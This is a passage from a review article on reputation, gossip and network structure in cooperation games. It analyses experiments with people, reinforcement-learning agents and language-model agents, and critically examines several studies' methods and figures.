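In *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment*, Lozano, Antonioni and colleagues (2018) simulated larger groups over longer periods and found a similar pattern. They calibrated their agents on the participants' behaviour, so the simulation extends the result but is not an independent test of it.

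Unreliable records can also reduce cooperation. In *Cooperation in an Uncertain and Dynamic World* (2020), Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues found that uncertainty about reputations lowered cooperation and welfare, and made people more forgiving towards defectors. The students in Antonioni and colleagues' experiment may have had less to lose from faking, because even true scores were vague. A score of 3 did not show whether someone had cooperated in the last round, and participants could not recognise their neighbours from one round to the next.

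### Who gains from reputation

Accurate reputations seem to reduce inequality more often than they increase it, at least among people who meet at random. Tsvetkova reanalysed nine experiments with groups of ten or more, comparing conditions with and without extra information about past behaviour. She measured how unequal the final earnings were and whether people who cooperated more also earned more.

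When experimenters assigned partners at random, records reduced inequality in seven of eight comparisons. When people chose their partners, records increased inequality in ten of 23 comparisons, with no clear pattern. The only statistically significant increases came from the 2015 experiment by Cuesta and colleagues. In that experiment, participants without records did not even know which of their neighbours had cooperated.

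Records usually helped cooperators get a better return. This happened in six of eight comparisons with random partners, too few to rule out chance. Among people who chose their partners, it happened in 12 of 15 comparisons, after Tsvetkova excluded eight in which nearly everyone cooperated. Her test counts only the direction of each difference, not its size. Several comparisons also share the same control group, so they are not fully independent, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

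### The missing comparison

No experiment appears to have compared a complete network with a sparse random one while giving people the same information in both. The experiments on fixed networks mostly compared one sparse structure with another. Corten and colleagues used a complete network and varied only the information, while Gallo and Yan let participants decide how many links to form.

Such an experiment would be practical. Groups of 25 could play for 16 rounds with about four partners per round. On the sparse network, people would face the same partners every time. On the complete network, the experimenters would redraw each person's four partners every round, so any two people would meet about 2.7 times on average.

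To equalise information between the two networks, experimenters would have to hide partners' identities between rounds, as Antonioni and colleagues did, and show only each partner's record. If people could recognise their partners, those on the sparse network would learn much more about them from experience, even if everyone saw the same public records, and this could explain a difference in cooperation.

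## Do agents that learn by trial and error depend on the network in the same way?

Reinforcement learners try different actions and repeat those that do well, rather than copying others, so an agent can learn to cooperate even if none of its neighbours do. Much of the theory above depends on agents copying their neighbours. In the b/c > k rule, for instance, cooperators are next to each other because each new cooperator has copied a neighbour. Learners also form cooperative clusters in some simulations, but for other reasons, and sparse networks do not always help them cooperate.

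### Learning from one's own rewards

In Q-learning, a common method, an agent keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. After acting, it moves that estimate a small step towards

reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next situation).

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose Ada has γ = 0.9 and values good standing at 10 and bad standing at 6. If helping lowers her payoff by 1 and keeps her in good standing, her estimate of the value of helping moves towards −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If refusing puts her in bad standing, her estimate for refusing moves towards 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so she learns to help. Agents also occasionally pick an action at random, so even a population of defectors keeps trying cooperation.

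Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when such learners can sustain cooperation in a well-mixed population. Discriminators are stable against defection if

γq > c/b.

This is the earlier condition, q > c/b, with γ added because an agent that refuses to help doesn't lose help until the next round. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, donors must know more than 37% of reputations instead of 33%.

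In a simulation of 100 learners who all began by defecting, the population moved to discrimination. But the simulation used image scoring as its judging rule, and agents learned only how to treat good recipients. They were programmed to refuse bad ones, so the simulation didn't test the decision where image scoring fails.

Geng and colleagues also ran a common-pool game without reputation, in which agents with fewer links learned to cooperate sooner. They attribute this to chance. An agent with few links averages few results before each update, so its estimates fluctuate more and are more likely to make it stop defecting. Their condition for cooperation to last does not depend on the number of links, so in this model having fewer links helps cooperation start but does not make it more stable.

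Older simulations without reputation give conflicting results on whether the network affects learners. In *Learning and innovative elements of strategy adoption rules expand cooperative network topologies* (2007), moving 37 of 900 links completely changed how much imitators cooperated, while Q-learners cooperated about equally on small-world and scale-free networks. *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) also reports that network structure made no difference to reinforcement learners.

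*Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017) finds that networks help agents cooperate at some combinations of b/c and degree, roughly as in an experiment with people. Its agents repeat actions that earn more than they aspire to. Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini (2023), in *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning*, found that having fewer neighbours can even hurt. Their agents could give up some of their payoff to find out whether they would meet a partner again, and those who cooperated by default did worse when they had few neighbours.

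### How clusters form without copying

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 learners on a square grid with four neighbours each. Their method, LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward), gives every agent two neural networks. One decides whether to cooperate with all four neighbours or defect against all four, and the other rates each neighbour. An agent's reputation P, between 0 and 1, is a running average of its neighbours' ratings. The agent then learns from

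reward = payoff × [β + (1 − β)P].

At β = 0.6, an agent with a perfect reputation learns from its full payoff, and an agent with a reputation of 0 learns from 60% of its payoff.

Ratings therefore change what neighbours learn. The rating network is trained to influence neighbours in ways that raise the agent's own payoff, with a small penalty for disagreeing with others who rate the same neighbour. (As printed, the formula for the payoff part always equals zero, because it adds up each neighbour's difference from the average. The software presumably uses the differences one at a time.)

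At a temptation of T = 1.33, defectors spread while the ratings are still uninformative. Agents then learn to rate defectors close to 0, and small groups of cooperators survive. Once the ratings are accurate, these groups grow and the areas of defection break up. Learners without reputations form no lasting clusters, and fewer than a quarter of them cooperate even when a cooperator loses nothing by meeting a defector.

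Cooperation on the grid collapsed over a narrow range of temptations, from 82% at T = 1.30 to 15% at T = 1.37. A rough calculation made for this reference suggests that cooperation is worthwhile only for agents whose neighbours mostly cooperate, which may explain the collapse. The calculation assumes that defectors have a reputation of 0 and cooperators 0.75, about the average that Ren and colleagues report at T = 1.37. A cooperator loses 0.33 to each defector it meets. At T = 1.30, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 2.67 and learns from 90% of that, or 2.40. A defector with the same neighbours earns 3.90 and learns from 60%, or 2.34. With only two cooperating neighbours, a cooperator learns from 1.21 and a defector from 1.56, so defecting is better.

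The table shows the cooperation Ren and colleagues measured at three values of β. According to this calculation, the number in brackets is how many of the four neighbours must cooperate for cooperating to be the better choice.

| Temptation T | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 98% (3) | 82% (3) | 15% (4) |
| 1.33 | 98% (3) | 55% (3) | 4% (even 4 is too few) |
| 1.35 | 98% (3) | 33% (4) | 0% (even 4 is too few) |
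| 1.37 | 92% (3) | 15% (4) | 0% (even 4 is too few) |

The point of collapse thus depends heavily on β, which belongs to the learning rule and not to the network.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergence of cooperation* how a cluster of cooperators can expand without agents copying each other. They put 10,000 Q-learners on a similar grid. Each agent's reward combined its own payoff with its neighbours' average payoff, which counted for more when the neighbours had higher reputations. In runs where cooperation prevailed, agents learned to cooperate when enough of their neighbours did, so a defector at the edge of a cluster was likely to switch if at least two of its neighbours cooperated. The agents still needed information about their neighbours, because the neighbours' payoffs and reputations affected their reward.

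Their payoffs match a donation game. The population could reach full cooperation when the benefit was at least about 3.4 times the cost. At a ratio of about 3.1, some runs ended with roughly 80% cooperation and others with none, depending on whether a cluster survived the early spread of defection.

In both models, agents learn from something other than their own payoff, and cooperation depends heavily on this. When Ren and colleagues let agents see reputations but learn from payoffs alone, cooperation fell from 98% to zero at T = 1.3 and a loss of 0.3. At the same T and a loss of 0.33, cooperation fell from 82% to 35% when 10% of the agents put payoffs ahead of reputation, and it disappeared when 30% did.

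Learning how to rate others mattered much less. When image scoring replaced the learned ratings, cooperation was only two to five percentage points lower. There was no cooperation under stern judging, probably because these agents must treat all their neighbours alike. A cooperator with one bad neighbour cannot refuse to help only that neighbour, so under stern judging it gets a bad rating for helping a bad neighbour.

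### Fixed neighbours and reshuffled partners

Ren and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of degree. They ran LR2 on three lattices and in well-mixed populations where agents met one, four or eight opponents per round.

| Partners per round | Cooperation at T = 1.30 | Cooperation at T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 fixed neighbours | 97% | 65% |
| 4 fixed neighbours | 82% | 15% |
| 8 fixed neighbours | 1% | 0% |
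| 1 from the whole population | 99% | 99% |
| 4 from the whole population | 99% | 98% |
| 8 from the whole population | 0% | 0% |

Among the lattices, fewer neighbours meant more cooperation, as the theory of imitation predicts. But agents with four partners did far better when the partners came from the whole population than when they were fixed neighbours in the sparse network, so LR2 doesn't depend on clusters.

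Cooperation ended in both settings when agents had eight partners. The payoff calculation can't explain this, because the share of partners who must cooperate (about 71% at T = 1.30) doesn't depend on how many there are. Ren and colleagues suggest that larger groups dilute the effect of reputation. An agent may find it harder to learn what effect its rating of one partner has when seven others also affect its payoff.

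### Learning the value of a reputation from payoffs alone

If Ada refuses Bo today, her punishment comes later, from someone else, by way of opinions she may never observe. It is hard for her to learn which of her past actions caused it. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, call this the influence attribution problem. Their learner builds a model of how each of the other agents judges and treats people, then uses calculus to trace the effect of its own behaviour through those models. For a single future turn as recipient, the effect of helping slightly more is

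−c + b × (change in report) × (change in reputation per report) × (change in help per unit of reputation).

Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and that when Ada helps fully, the recipient's report about her rises by 1. If this raises her reputation by 0.5, and each unit of reputation raises the next donor's help by 0.8, then helping earns her 3 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 and costs her 1. The full method adds up every such path through the population, including those that pass through Ada's reports about others.

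In the hardest test, an agent using the new method faced an unconditional defector and an agent who helped more when both their reputations were high. It earned 99% of the payoff available under full cooperation, without any bonus for reputation, while LR2 and a standard learning method settled on almost never helping. The new method's success depended partly on repeated meetings. When each pair met only once per episode, which ruled out direct reciprocity, its payoff fell to 79% and it began giving everyone the same report.

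Lin and colleagues matched agents at random, without a network, and fixed the behaviour of every agent except one learner. The result shows that a single learner can fit into a society that already rewards good reputations, but a population of learners would have to create those rewards itself.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) attempted this with COOPER, a method described in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In each step, all ten agents pair up at random for a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. Network links are used only for gossip. Before playing, an agent combines its own ratings of others with those of its network neighbours. Afterwards, it updates its rating of its partner based on their last two encounters. Agents use the game's payoffs to learn how to combine, update and act on the ratings.

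Song and colleagues see a flaw in LR2's reward formula, which scales losses as well as gains. When a defector exploits an agent with a good reputation, the formula enlarges that agent's loss, which discourages the agents who should keep cooperating.

COOPER agents cooperated most on a scale-free network, where a few hubs have many links, less on a small-world network and least on a fully connected one. Song and colleagues attribute this to the hubs. But the three networks also have about 3, 4 and 9 links per agent, respectively, so having fewer links could also explain the ranking.

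Direct reciprocity also contributes to cooperation, since any two agents meet about five times per episode. Removing gossip reduced cooperation but did not eliminate it, whereas agents that did not learn from their own encounters never began to cooperate.

### Hubs and leaves

On the fully connected network, all ten agents learned the same odd pattern. They tended to defect against a partner after both had cooperated, and to cooperate after both had defected. Two such agents alternate between cooperating and defecting, so each averages 0.1 per round instead of the 0.2 they would get from steady cooperation.

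Song and colleagues call the pattern a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. However, they work through an example with only a single defection. In that example, each agent's next move depends only on its own last move, so a partner who always defected would earn 0.5 every other round, an average of 0.25 per round.

Agents on the scale-free network learned different patterns depending on their position. The hub behaved much like the agents on the fully connected network. A "leaf", an agent with few links, always cooperated except after mutual cooperation, when it cooperated only some of the time. Song and colleagues explain that a hub hears from so many others that its position is similar to that of a fully connected agent, while a leaf relies on its own encounters and a few informants. But one hub and one leaf in a population of ten are weak evidence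 for a general difference.

In another experiment, a single COOPER learner sat at the hub among nine agents who refused anyone with a reputation of 0.5 or less. Reputations started at 0, so without the learner these agents would have kept refusing. Each time the learner helped an agent, that agent's rating of the learner rose by 0.25, so three acts of help raised the rating above 0.5.

Gossip probably made this investment worthwhile. Without it, the learner would give up 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to win over one agent and regain only 0.2 in each of the two or so encounters left in the episode. With gossip, helping one agent also improves the learner's standing with others. The learner kept cooperating, and the others began to help it. It then rated them more highly, its ratings spread from the hub, and they began to help one another.

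The nine agents were ready to reward a good reputation, so the experiment does not show that a hub can get unconditional defectors to cooperate. Song and colleagues also compared COOPER with other learning methods in this test, but not with a COOPER learner at the edge of the network, so the effect of the hub position itself is unknown.

When all agents used COOPER on scale-free networks, cooperation was 73% with 10 agents, 40% with 30 and 34% with 60. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip travels more slowly in larger networks, where the average distance between agents grows from about 1.6 links to about 3. The larger populations also completed fewer episodes, because their episodes were longer but the number of training steps was the same. This could explain some of the decline.

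Other settings affected cooperation about as much. With 10 agents, cooperation fell from 73% to 38% when everyone started with the best possible rating instead of a neutral one, and to 47% when agents could manipulate the gossip they passed on. Song and colleagues averaged their results over only six runs.

### How far gossip travels

Wu and Silva varied the reach of gossip. Agents used fixed rules to rate those they observed, then averaged their opinions with those of everyone within a given distance. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, 15 agents split into three new groups of five in every round. They cooperated in about 95% of rounds whether the reach was 5, 10 or unlimited, while agents without reputations learned to defect.

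Wu and Silva suggest that reshuffling makes gossip redundant. Each agent meets four of the other 14 in every round, so after ten rounds it has about a 97% chance of having met any particular agent. An episode lasts 1,000 rounds, so gossip would add little information. Wu and Silva don't report a run of this game with reputation but no gossip, which would be the obvious way to check this.

Another possible explanation is that each agent learns from a reward equal to its payoff plus its reputation, which lies between −1 and 1. Mutual cooperation gives each agent a payoff of 2, and a lone defector among cooperators gets 3. Once reputations have settled, a cooperator among cooperators therefore gets a reward of 2 + 1 = 3 and a lone defector gets 3 − 1 = 2, so defecting is worse even if nobody ever refuses to cooperate with a defector. Among defectors, who get a payoff of 1 each and no rating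 for defecting against each other, a lone cooperator would do about as well as the rest (0 + 1 against 1 + 0).

Adding reputation to the reward thus gives agents a motive to keep their reputation high. The formula averages reputation over the whole population however far gossip spreads, so limiting gossip never makes the consequences of bad behaviour local. The 95% figure shows that agents can learn to earn a reputation bonus, but it is weak evidence about whether indirect reciprocity would make them cooperate without one.

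Reach made more difference in Harvest, a game in which ten agents move around a map collecting apples. Apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby, and they don't grow back once an area is bare. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. An agent's reputation suffers if it takes one of the last two apples in view or fires at an agent in good standing.

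Without reputation, agents depleted the apples on the map and ended with about 50 each per episode. With reputation, they collected more than 110 each in all three versions, even the one in which they shared no opinions, so most of the gain came from reputation rather than gossip. Sharing opinions more widely raised returns further and led agents to spread their harvesting over more of the episode, which is how Wu and Silva measure sustainability.

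With unlimited reach, however, apples were less equally distributed and agents removed each other slightly more often. Wu and Silva suggest that a bad reputation known to everyone exposes an agent to repeated attacks, which leave it less chance to recover. Consistent with this, agents aimed their beams most accurately at those in bad standing when reach was unlimited. A reach of 5 kept most of the gain in sustainability without the loss of equality.

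### Which links the studies change

Agents that learn by trial and error do not copy each other, so a study of them can vary only who plays with whom and who gets information from whom. The main studies of networks and gossip differ in which of these they vary.

| Study | Who plays whom | Who shares opinions | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Lattice neighbours or random partners | Those who play together | Play and information together |
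| Song and colleagues | Random pairs | Network neighbours | Information |
| Wu and Silva, Prisoner's Dilemma | Reshuffled groups of five | Agents within reach | Information |
| Wu and Silva, Harvest | Everyone on one map | Agents within reach | Information |

None of these studies uses an Erdős–Rényi graph, so none tests the effect of its mean degree. Ren and colleagues vary the number of neighbours on lattices, but an agent with more neighbours also gets more raters and plays more games per round. A cleaner test would change only the number of links, keeping the number of games per round and the reward formula fixed.

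## Do language-model agents form cooperative clusters when they share reputations?

Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can play these games without first learning from rewards because they can read the rules and other agents' records as ordinary sentences. In one experiment, agents that shared reputations formed links with cooperators and cut links with defectors, and almost all ended up cooperating. In another, agents never met the same partner twice but cooperated about as much, so they cannot have needed clusters.

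### How RepuNet works

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reputation system called RepuNet and tests it on groups of 20 agents. It comes from a different team than LR2. The agents start without links and meet in pairs. The language model makes every judgement in response to a written prompt, without a fixed rule.

1. Ada writes a short description of Bo's reputation and gives it a score between −1 and 1. She takes into account what Bo just did and what she thought of him before.
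2. She also updates her own reputation, meaning how she believes others see her.
3. She decides whether to make, keep or cut a link to Bo. The link records that she is willing to play him again, and it doesn't need his consent.
4. If Bo's behaviour pleased or annoyed her, she may gossip about him to someone in her network, say Cy.
5. Cy rates how credible the gossip is, based on Ada's reputation and on how much earlier gossip he found unreliable. He then updates his opinion of Bo and may cut his link to him. If he has never met Bo, he can't form a link on the strength of gossip alone.

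The main tests used GPT-4o mini. Ren and colleagues told ten agents they were rational and self-interested, and told the other ten they were altruistic.

The agents faced three scenarios. The first was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave each agent 3, mutual defection gave each 1, and a lone defector got 5 while its partner got 0. In the second, agents talked in pairs and decided every five rounds whether to join an energy-saving programme. In the third, a trustee promised an investor a share of the proceeds, the investment doubled, and the trustee then kept or broke the promise. The table shows average cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs.

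| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ren and colleagues got similar results with two other models. RepuNet raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

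The ten altruists alone can't account for the 93% cooperation rate with RepuNet. If all 20 agents played equally often, the altruists could contribute at most 50 percentage points, so the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least 86% of the time. Under the same assumption, even the altruists cooperated at most 18% of the time without RepuNet.

### How strong is the evidence for clusters?

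Ren and colleagues report that agents with good reputations formed dense, lasting clusters and isolated those with bad ones. Their evidence is a set of network drawings from one of the five runs, with each agent coloured by reputation and sized by its number of mutual links. The drawings don't show whether cooperators linked to one another more often than they would by chance. One could test this by comparing the number of links between cooperators with the number expected if the same links were placed at random.

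In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents without RepuNet formed few links of any kind, so agents with RepuNet would look more clustered simply because they had more links. The cooperation rate was 93%, which is what 20 agents would produce if one or two always defected, so there were also few defectors to isolate. The energy programme gives better evidence of selective linking, because agents without RepuNet linked to others indiscriminately there.

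Even if the clusters are real, they may not have sustained cooperation. Removing reputations simultaneously removed agents' opinions of others, their basis for choosing partners, and their descriptions of their own reputations. For those descriptions, agents are prompted to assess their own trustworthiness and willingness to help, which might make them more cooperative regardless of their links. Running RepuNet with fixed links would separate the effect of partner choice from the effects of the other two.

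Gossip added only two to four percentage points. Agents could meet the same partners again and judge them firsthand, so they may have had little to learn from others. The gossip may also have given little warning about bad partners, since about 90% of it in the energy programme was positive.

### Strangers who read public gossip

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied a population that was much closer to well-mixed. Their agents played a donation game with randomly drawn partners, and no pair met twice, which ruled out direct reciprocity. After each encounter, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors could read all the messages before deciding whether to help. Every agent was instructed to maximise its own long-term payoff.

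In theory, public gossip can sustain cooperation here if the discount factor γ is at least c/b and the game has no known last round. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium the agents will reach. The table shows results for γ = 0.99 and no known last round.

| Model | Type | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
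| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |

Gossip raised cooperation with all eight models, but the lower averages are uncertain. Qwen3's average has a standard error of 24 percentage points, and its agents earned nearly equal amounts within each run. This suggests that cooperation was almost full in some runs and collapsed in others.

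When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never gossiped, the other agents helped it less and less as criticism of it accumulated. In most cases the agents also earned more than a pair of defectors who praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else.

Judging by the reported scores, each agent acted as donor only four times per run, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether cooperation would last through hundreds of rounds as mistakes accumulate.

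### What the two experiments can't tell us about networks

GPT-4o mini cooperated 93% of the time in RepuNet's Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents chose their links, and 99% of the time in the other experiment, among strangers who never met again. Persistent clusters can't form among such strangers, so this model can cooperate at a very high rate without them.

This comparison doesn't rule out an effect of the network, because the experiments also differ in their games, prompts and information. Zhu and colleagues also object that RepuNet seeds its population with altruists. The control conditions show the effect of such differences. Without reputations or gossip, GPT-4o mini cooperated 9% of the time in RepuNet, where half the agents had altruistic instructions, and 36% of the time in the other experiment, where none did. The six-point gap between the two full systems could easily come from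 the set-up.

Gossip added three points in RepuNet's Prisoner's Dilemma and 63 points among strangers. This difference fits the experiments with people, in which extra records tended to help most when participants otherwise knew little about their partners.

### Agents on given networks

A few experiments place language-model agents on a given network, though without a reputation system. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to repeat a large experiment originally done with people. They placed 625 agents on a lattice, with four neighbours each, and 604 agents on a network where each had between two and 16 neighbours. Agents saw what their neighbours had done and earned in the previous round. In a control condition, the links changed at random every round, but each agent kept the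 same number of them.

| Average cooperation | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed links | 37% | 29% |
| Lattice, changing links | 29% | 24% |
| Uneven network, fixed links | 41% | 31% |
| Uneven network, changing links | 32% | 36% |

People cooperated about eight points more when their neighbours stayed the same. The agents did too on the lattice, but on the uneven network they cooperated more when their neighbours changed. Of the nine models, which differed widely on the same lattice, Llama 4 matched people most closely. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice between these two networks.

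In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) placed 50 agents with different personalities on fixed networks with about four links per agent. After 100 rounds, both agents cooperated on 52% of links in a regular network, where everyone had exactly four neighbours, compared with 46% in a lightly rewired small-world network, 44% in a heavily rewired one and 47% in a scale-free one. Qiu concludes that tightly knit neighbourhoods protect cooperators and that shortcuts expose them to exploitation.

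Qiu's description of the networks contradicts this explanation. Agents cooperated most in the regular network, where their neighbours were least likely to be connected to each other. Its clustering coefficient was only 0.09, the lowest of the four, while the lightly rewired network's was 0.34. A ring with four neighbours per agent would have a coefficient of 0.5, so the "regular" network was probably a random graph in which every agent had the same number of neighbours.

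Other changes affected cooperation much more than the network did. When agents could no longer see how often their neighbours cooperated, cooperation fell from about 45% to 25%. On the scale-free network, giving the five best-connected agents a sociable personality instead of a commanding one raised cooperation from 28% to 68%.

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing a complete network with a sparse random one. Eight agents, two from each of four models, played for 16 rounds and could add or drop links. Helping cost $0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour $0.10. One set of runs began with a dense small-world network, in which agents had an average of 6.25 neighbours out of a possible seven. Another began with an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which they averaged 2.5.

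Cooperation was 66% on the dense network and 76% on the sparse random graph. Most of this difference came from one model, Gemma3, whose cooperation rose from 44% to 81%, while Llama3's fell from 97% to 87%. A likely reason for the higher cooperation on the random graph is that agents had more choice of new partners. An agent with 2.5 neighbours out of a possible seven can still pick from four or five others, while an agent with 6.25 has almost nobody left to add. Fardnia and colleagues suggest instead that the random structure let agents interact more broadly, which is less likely because those agents had fewer partners. By the end, agents on the random graph had five neighbours on average, so the network was no longer sparse.

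The wording of the instructions affected cooperation more than the starting network did. Agents cooperated 65% of the time under neutral instructions and 93% when told to maximise everyone's wealth. Learning agents can respond quite differently to similar graphs. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), most runs with reinforcement learners ended in complete defection on Erdős–Rényi graphs with a link probability above 0.2. Fardnia and colleagues used a link probability of 0.3, which is within that range.

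No published experiment appears to put language-model agents that share reputations on both a fixed complete graph and a fixed sparse random one.

### Agents that already know the game

Simulated agents have to learn, by copying a successful neighbour or by trial and error, that they benefit from treating others according to reputation, whereas language models have probably read about the Prisoner's Dilemma many times. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, cooperative agents explained their choices by saying that a good reputation would bring them help later. Reasoning models mostly defected when the game had a known last round, which is the textbook strategy, while some chat models still cooperated.

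This could remove one of the main advantages of a sparse network, its ability to keep rare discriminators next to each other. If every agent can work out the value of a reputation before the first round, discriminators are common from the start, and cooperation may not need a cluster to spread from. These agents also don't copy their neighbours' strategies, so any clusters must form because agents choose their partners or respond to what their neighbours do.

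Knowing the game doesn't guarantee cooperation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that six recent models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas.

### Shared training and shared judgements

Models also have their own standards for assigning good reputations. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) had 21 models judge donors in 43,200 short scenarios. With one exception, the models judged that helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. They disagreed about how to judge donors who help or refuse bad recipients, as the four judging rules do.

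Most of the models fell between image scoring and simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one close to stern judging, and two others leaned towards shunning. Pires and colleagues then simulated populations using these judgements, with b/c = 5. With public reputations, cooperation was about 96% for norms near stern judging, 75% near simple standing, 51% near image scoring and 24% near shunning. With private reputations, the judgements of Llama 3.3 70B produced almost no cooperation, as the theory of stern judging predicts.

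Newer models still seem unlikely to approve of a justified refusal to cooperate. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-person game. Both models mostly approved of cooperating and disapproved of defecting, whatever the other players' reputations. When given extra background on reputation, they approved more often of defecting if both other players had bad reputations, but seldom if only one did.

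In a fixed sparse network, such judges would penalise members of a cooperative cluster for refusing to cooperate with neighbouring defectors, and the members would lose their good reputations. RepuNet's agents can avoid this by cutting their links to defectors, which may be one reason clusters appear in an experiment where agents choose their partners.

Copies of one model should disagree less than independent observers do, which would make their private opinions behave more like a shared record. But they would also share mistakes. Pires and colleagues found that nearly all the models' verdicts varied with the gender and cultural background suggested by people's names, and a second opinion from the same model would not reliably correct this bias.

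Training also gives language-model agents a shared understanding of words such as "selfish", so separate communities of them are less likely to adopt opposite labels than the simulated communities of stern judges were. When Zhu and colleagues replaced written gossip with a 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless they told the agents which number was good.

Shared training may also make agents behave too similarly for clusters to form. On the lattice, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 7 percentage points among Llama 4 agents and 17 among people. If everyone cooperates about equally often, there are no distinct groups of cooperators and defectors.

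### Remembering many partners

A simulated agent can look up any number of reputations without error, but a language model has to find the relevant ones in its prompt. An agent with four neighbours needs four records, while one in a complete graph of 300 agents may need 299. A public log of gossip also grows with every encounter. A sparse network could therefore help language-model agents by giving them less to read, an advantage the simulations do not model.

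The evidence for this is indirect. Tewolde and colleagues found that repeated play sustained much less cooperation when partners varied, but changing partners also makes it harder to reward or punish anyone directly, even for an agent with perfect memory. In Qiu's experiment, deleting the history between two neighbours hardly changed cooperation, which suggests that the small model made little use of the records it had. Zhu and colleagues' games were too short to strain an agent's memory. A direct test would keep the partners and game the same and vary only the number of irrelevant records in the prompt.
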